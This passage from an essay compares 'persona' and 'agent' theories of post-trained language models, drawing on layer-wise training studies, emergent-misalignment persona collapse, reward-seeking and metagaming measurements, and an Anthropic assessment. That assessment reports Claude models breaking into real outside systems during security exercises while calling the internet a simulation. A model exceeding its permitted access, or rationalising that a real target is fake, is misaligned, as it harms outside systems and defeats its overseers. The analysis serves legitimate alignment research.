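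On the rival account, the simulator should be in a language model's early layers and the agent in its late ones. The model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. Changing an early layer disturbs everything that depends on it, so later training should mostly change the late layers. The account's proponents briefly tested this on a couple of small models and found some support, but the early layers changed too. The trial is very weak evidence because it was small and informal.

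Larger studies have since found evidence against the claim. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to one layer at a time in seven models, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and acting as an agent. Training a single layer often recovered most of the improvement from training the whole network. Training the middle layers helped most, and training those near either end helped much less. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) likewise found that the middle layers of a small model changed most, while the early and late layers stayed comparatively stable.

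For supervised post-training, which uses example answers, some of the effect starts in even earlier layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped layers between the original and post-trained versions of the model Apertus. Post-training had lowered the model's sensitivity score in judging short chats from −0.23 to −0.73. Restoring the first eight original layers brought the score back to −0.27. Putting the first eight post-trained layers into the original model lowered its score only to −0.31, so the early layers were necessary for the change but could not produce it alone.

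These results refute the simple picture in which the lower layers are a simulator and the upper layers are an agent, but not the broader account. An agent could use a simulator's knowledge without having its own layers, and the layers that training changes most aren't necessarily the ones that encode a goal.

### Whether reinforcement learning selects, distorts or replaces characters

The mathematics of success conditioning gives "selection" an exact meaning. Let g be the character and R = 1 mean that an answer earned its reward. Then

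P(y | R = 1) = Σ_g P(g | R = 1) P(y | g, R = 1).

The first factor shifts weight towards characters who succeed more often. The second changes what each character writes.

Selecting among the characters a network can already play cannot raise its success rate above that of the best character. Suppose a network is equally likely to play a careful solver, who gets 60% of problems right, and a bluffer, who gets 20%. Conditioning the choice of character on success raises the solver's probability to 75%, and further rounds bring it close to 100%. The network's success rate then approaches 60%. If a post-trained model does better than every character its base model can play, post-training must have changed the characters or added something else.

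In some experiments, reinforcement learning adds little that is new to a model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned a target behaviour perfectly under reinforcement learning when it had first received supervised training, but the base model never learned it. The base version of an older model, Qwen2-7B, did learn its target, presumably because it already produced the behaviour occasionally. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues used reinforcement learning and supervised training separately to train one model on the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning brought small gains and did little damage to other abilities, while supervised training brought larger gains and did more damage. They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies what a model can already do. By contrast, Marks and colleagues cite a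 study in which small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

There is also evidence of distortion, though it comes from supervised training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) had models answer 30 moral questions in the voices of 100 people, ten times each. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time originally, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently each character repeated its answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code.

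If training only moved weight from one character to another, asking for a particular character should still produce that character. The models showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so the damage was not a general decline in ability. Much of the damage also followed harmless training, which suggests that any fine-tuning can blur the characters. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new character will be.

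*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers respond less to instructions to play a character than models trained on examples do. This could mean that training has very firmly selected one character, or that the behaviour no longer depends on a character at all.

Replacement would look more like a system that pursues reward for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an earlier and a later stage of the same reinforcement learning run. The later model did more "metagaming", or reasoning about the test instead of the task, but direct measures of reward-seeking stayed roughly flat. The researchers think reward-seeking probably did increase and that metagaming spoiled the measurements. They may be right, but the flat results can't confirm it. An increase wouldn't prove replacement either,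 because pretraining text includes many people who care only about their grades, and a predictor could be playing a character like that.

*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can select for traits such as helpfulness, but argues that the theory is incomplete for present systems and will remain so for future ones. On the evidence so far, selection explains many effects of light post-training. Fine-tuning also distorts characters, but nobody has clearly observed it replacing them.

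### Agents at work on long tasks

Most of these experiments use short exchanges, but agents may work for hours. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 leading models through long programming sessions and found that some drifted well away from their usual Assistant character. A single message restating the character largely restored their usual manner. One would expect this if the network keeps inferring from the text so far who is speaking.

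In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found that the models had pursued the task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real.

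In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

A theory of predictors would predict something like this. Once the text says that the setting is simulated and shows the Assistant attacking it, the most likely continuation is that the attack goes on. Self-delusion would add to the effect, since the model wrote much of that text itself. Anthropic also found that momentum mattered. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

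If reinforcement learning had produced an agent that wants to finish tasks, its stated beliefs should influence its actions less, and the assessment also contains evidence of this. When the model was about to commit to its harmful plan, researchers added signs that the target was real. The share of replies acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went outside its limits about 45% of the time with or without these signs.

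The truth still affected what the model did, however. When a line in the text stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Another model, given permission to end an impossible task without penalty, always did so within four turns of losing its target. An agent that valued finishing above everything else would have carried on, but one that valued reward might have stopped, because the instructions promised no penalty for stopping.

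If the shoggoth view is right, the model might show signs of a goal beyond its assigned task. Anthropic found no such goal, no attempts to hide evidence and no coordination between copies. This lowers the probability of an agent with its own goals only a little, because a capable one might have had nothing to gain from revealing itself in a security exercise.

The training history does not settle the question either. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. More alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

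Anthropic designed the assessment to find out why its models had caused harm and whether its monitors would have caught them, not to decide between theories of what an assistant is. The assessment also covers only a few cases, which all come from exercises built by one outside partner and were studied because they went wrong. A more decisive experiment would give the same unfinished transcripts to the base model and to successive stages of post-training. If the base model continued the attack as readily as the post-trained models and ignored old reminders in the same way, prediction would be enough to explain the momentum. If the effect appeared only after reinforcement learning and grew as that training continued, the case for a separate agent would be much stronger.
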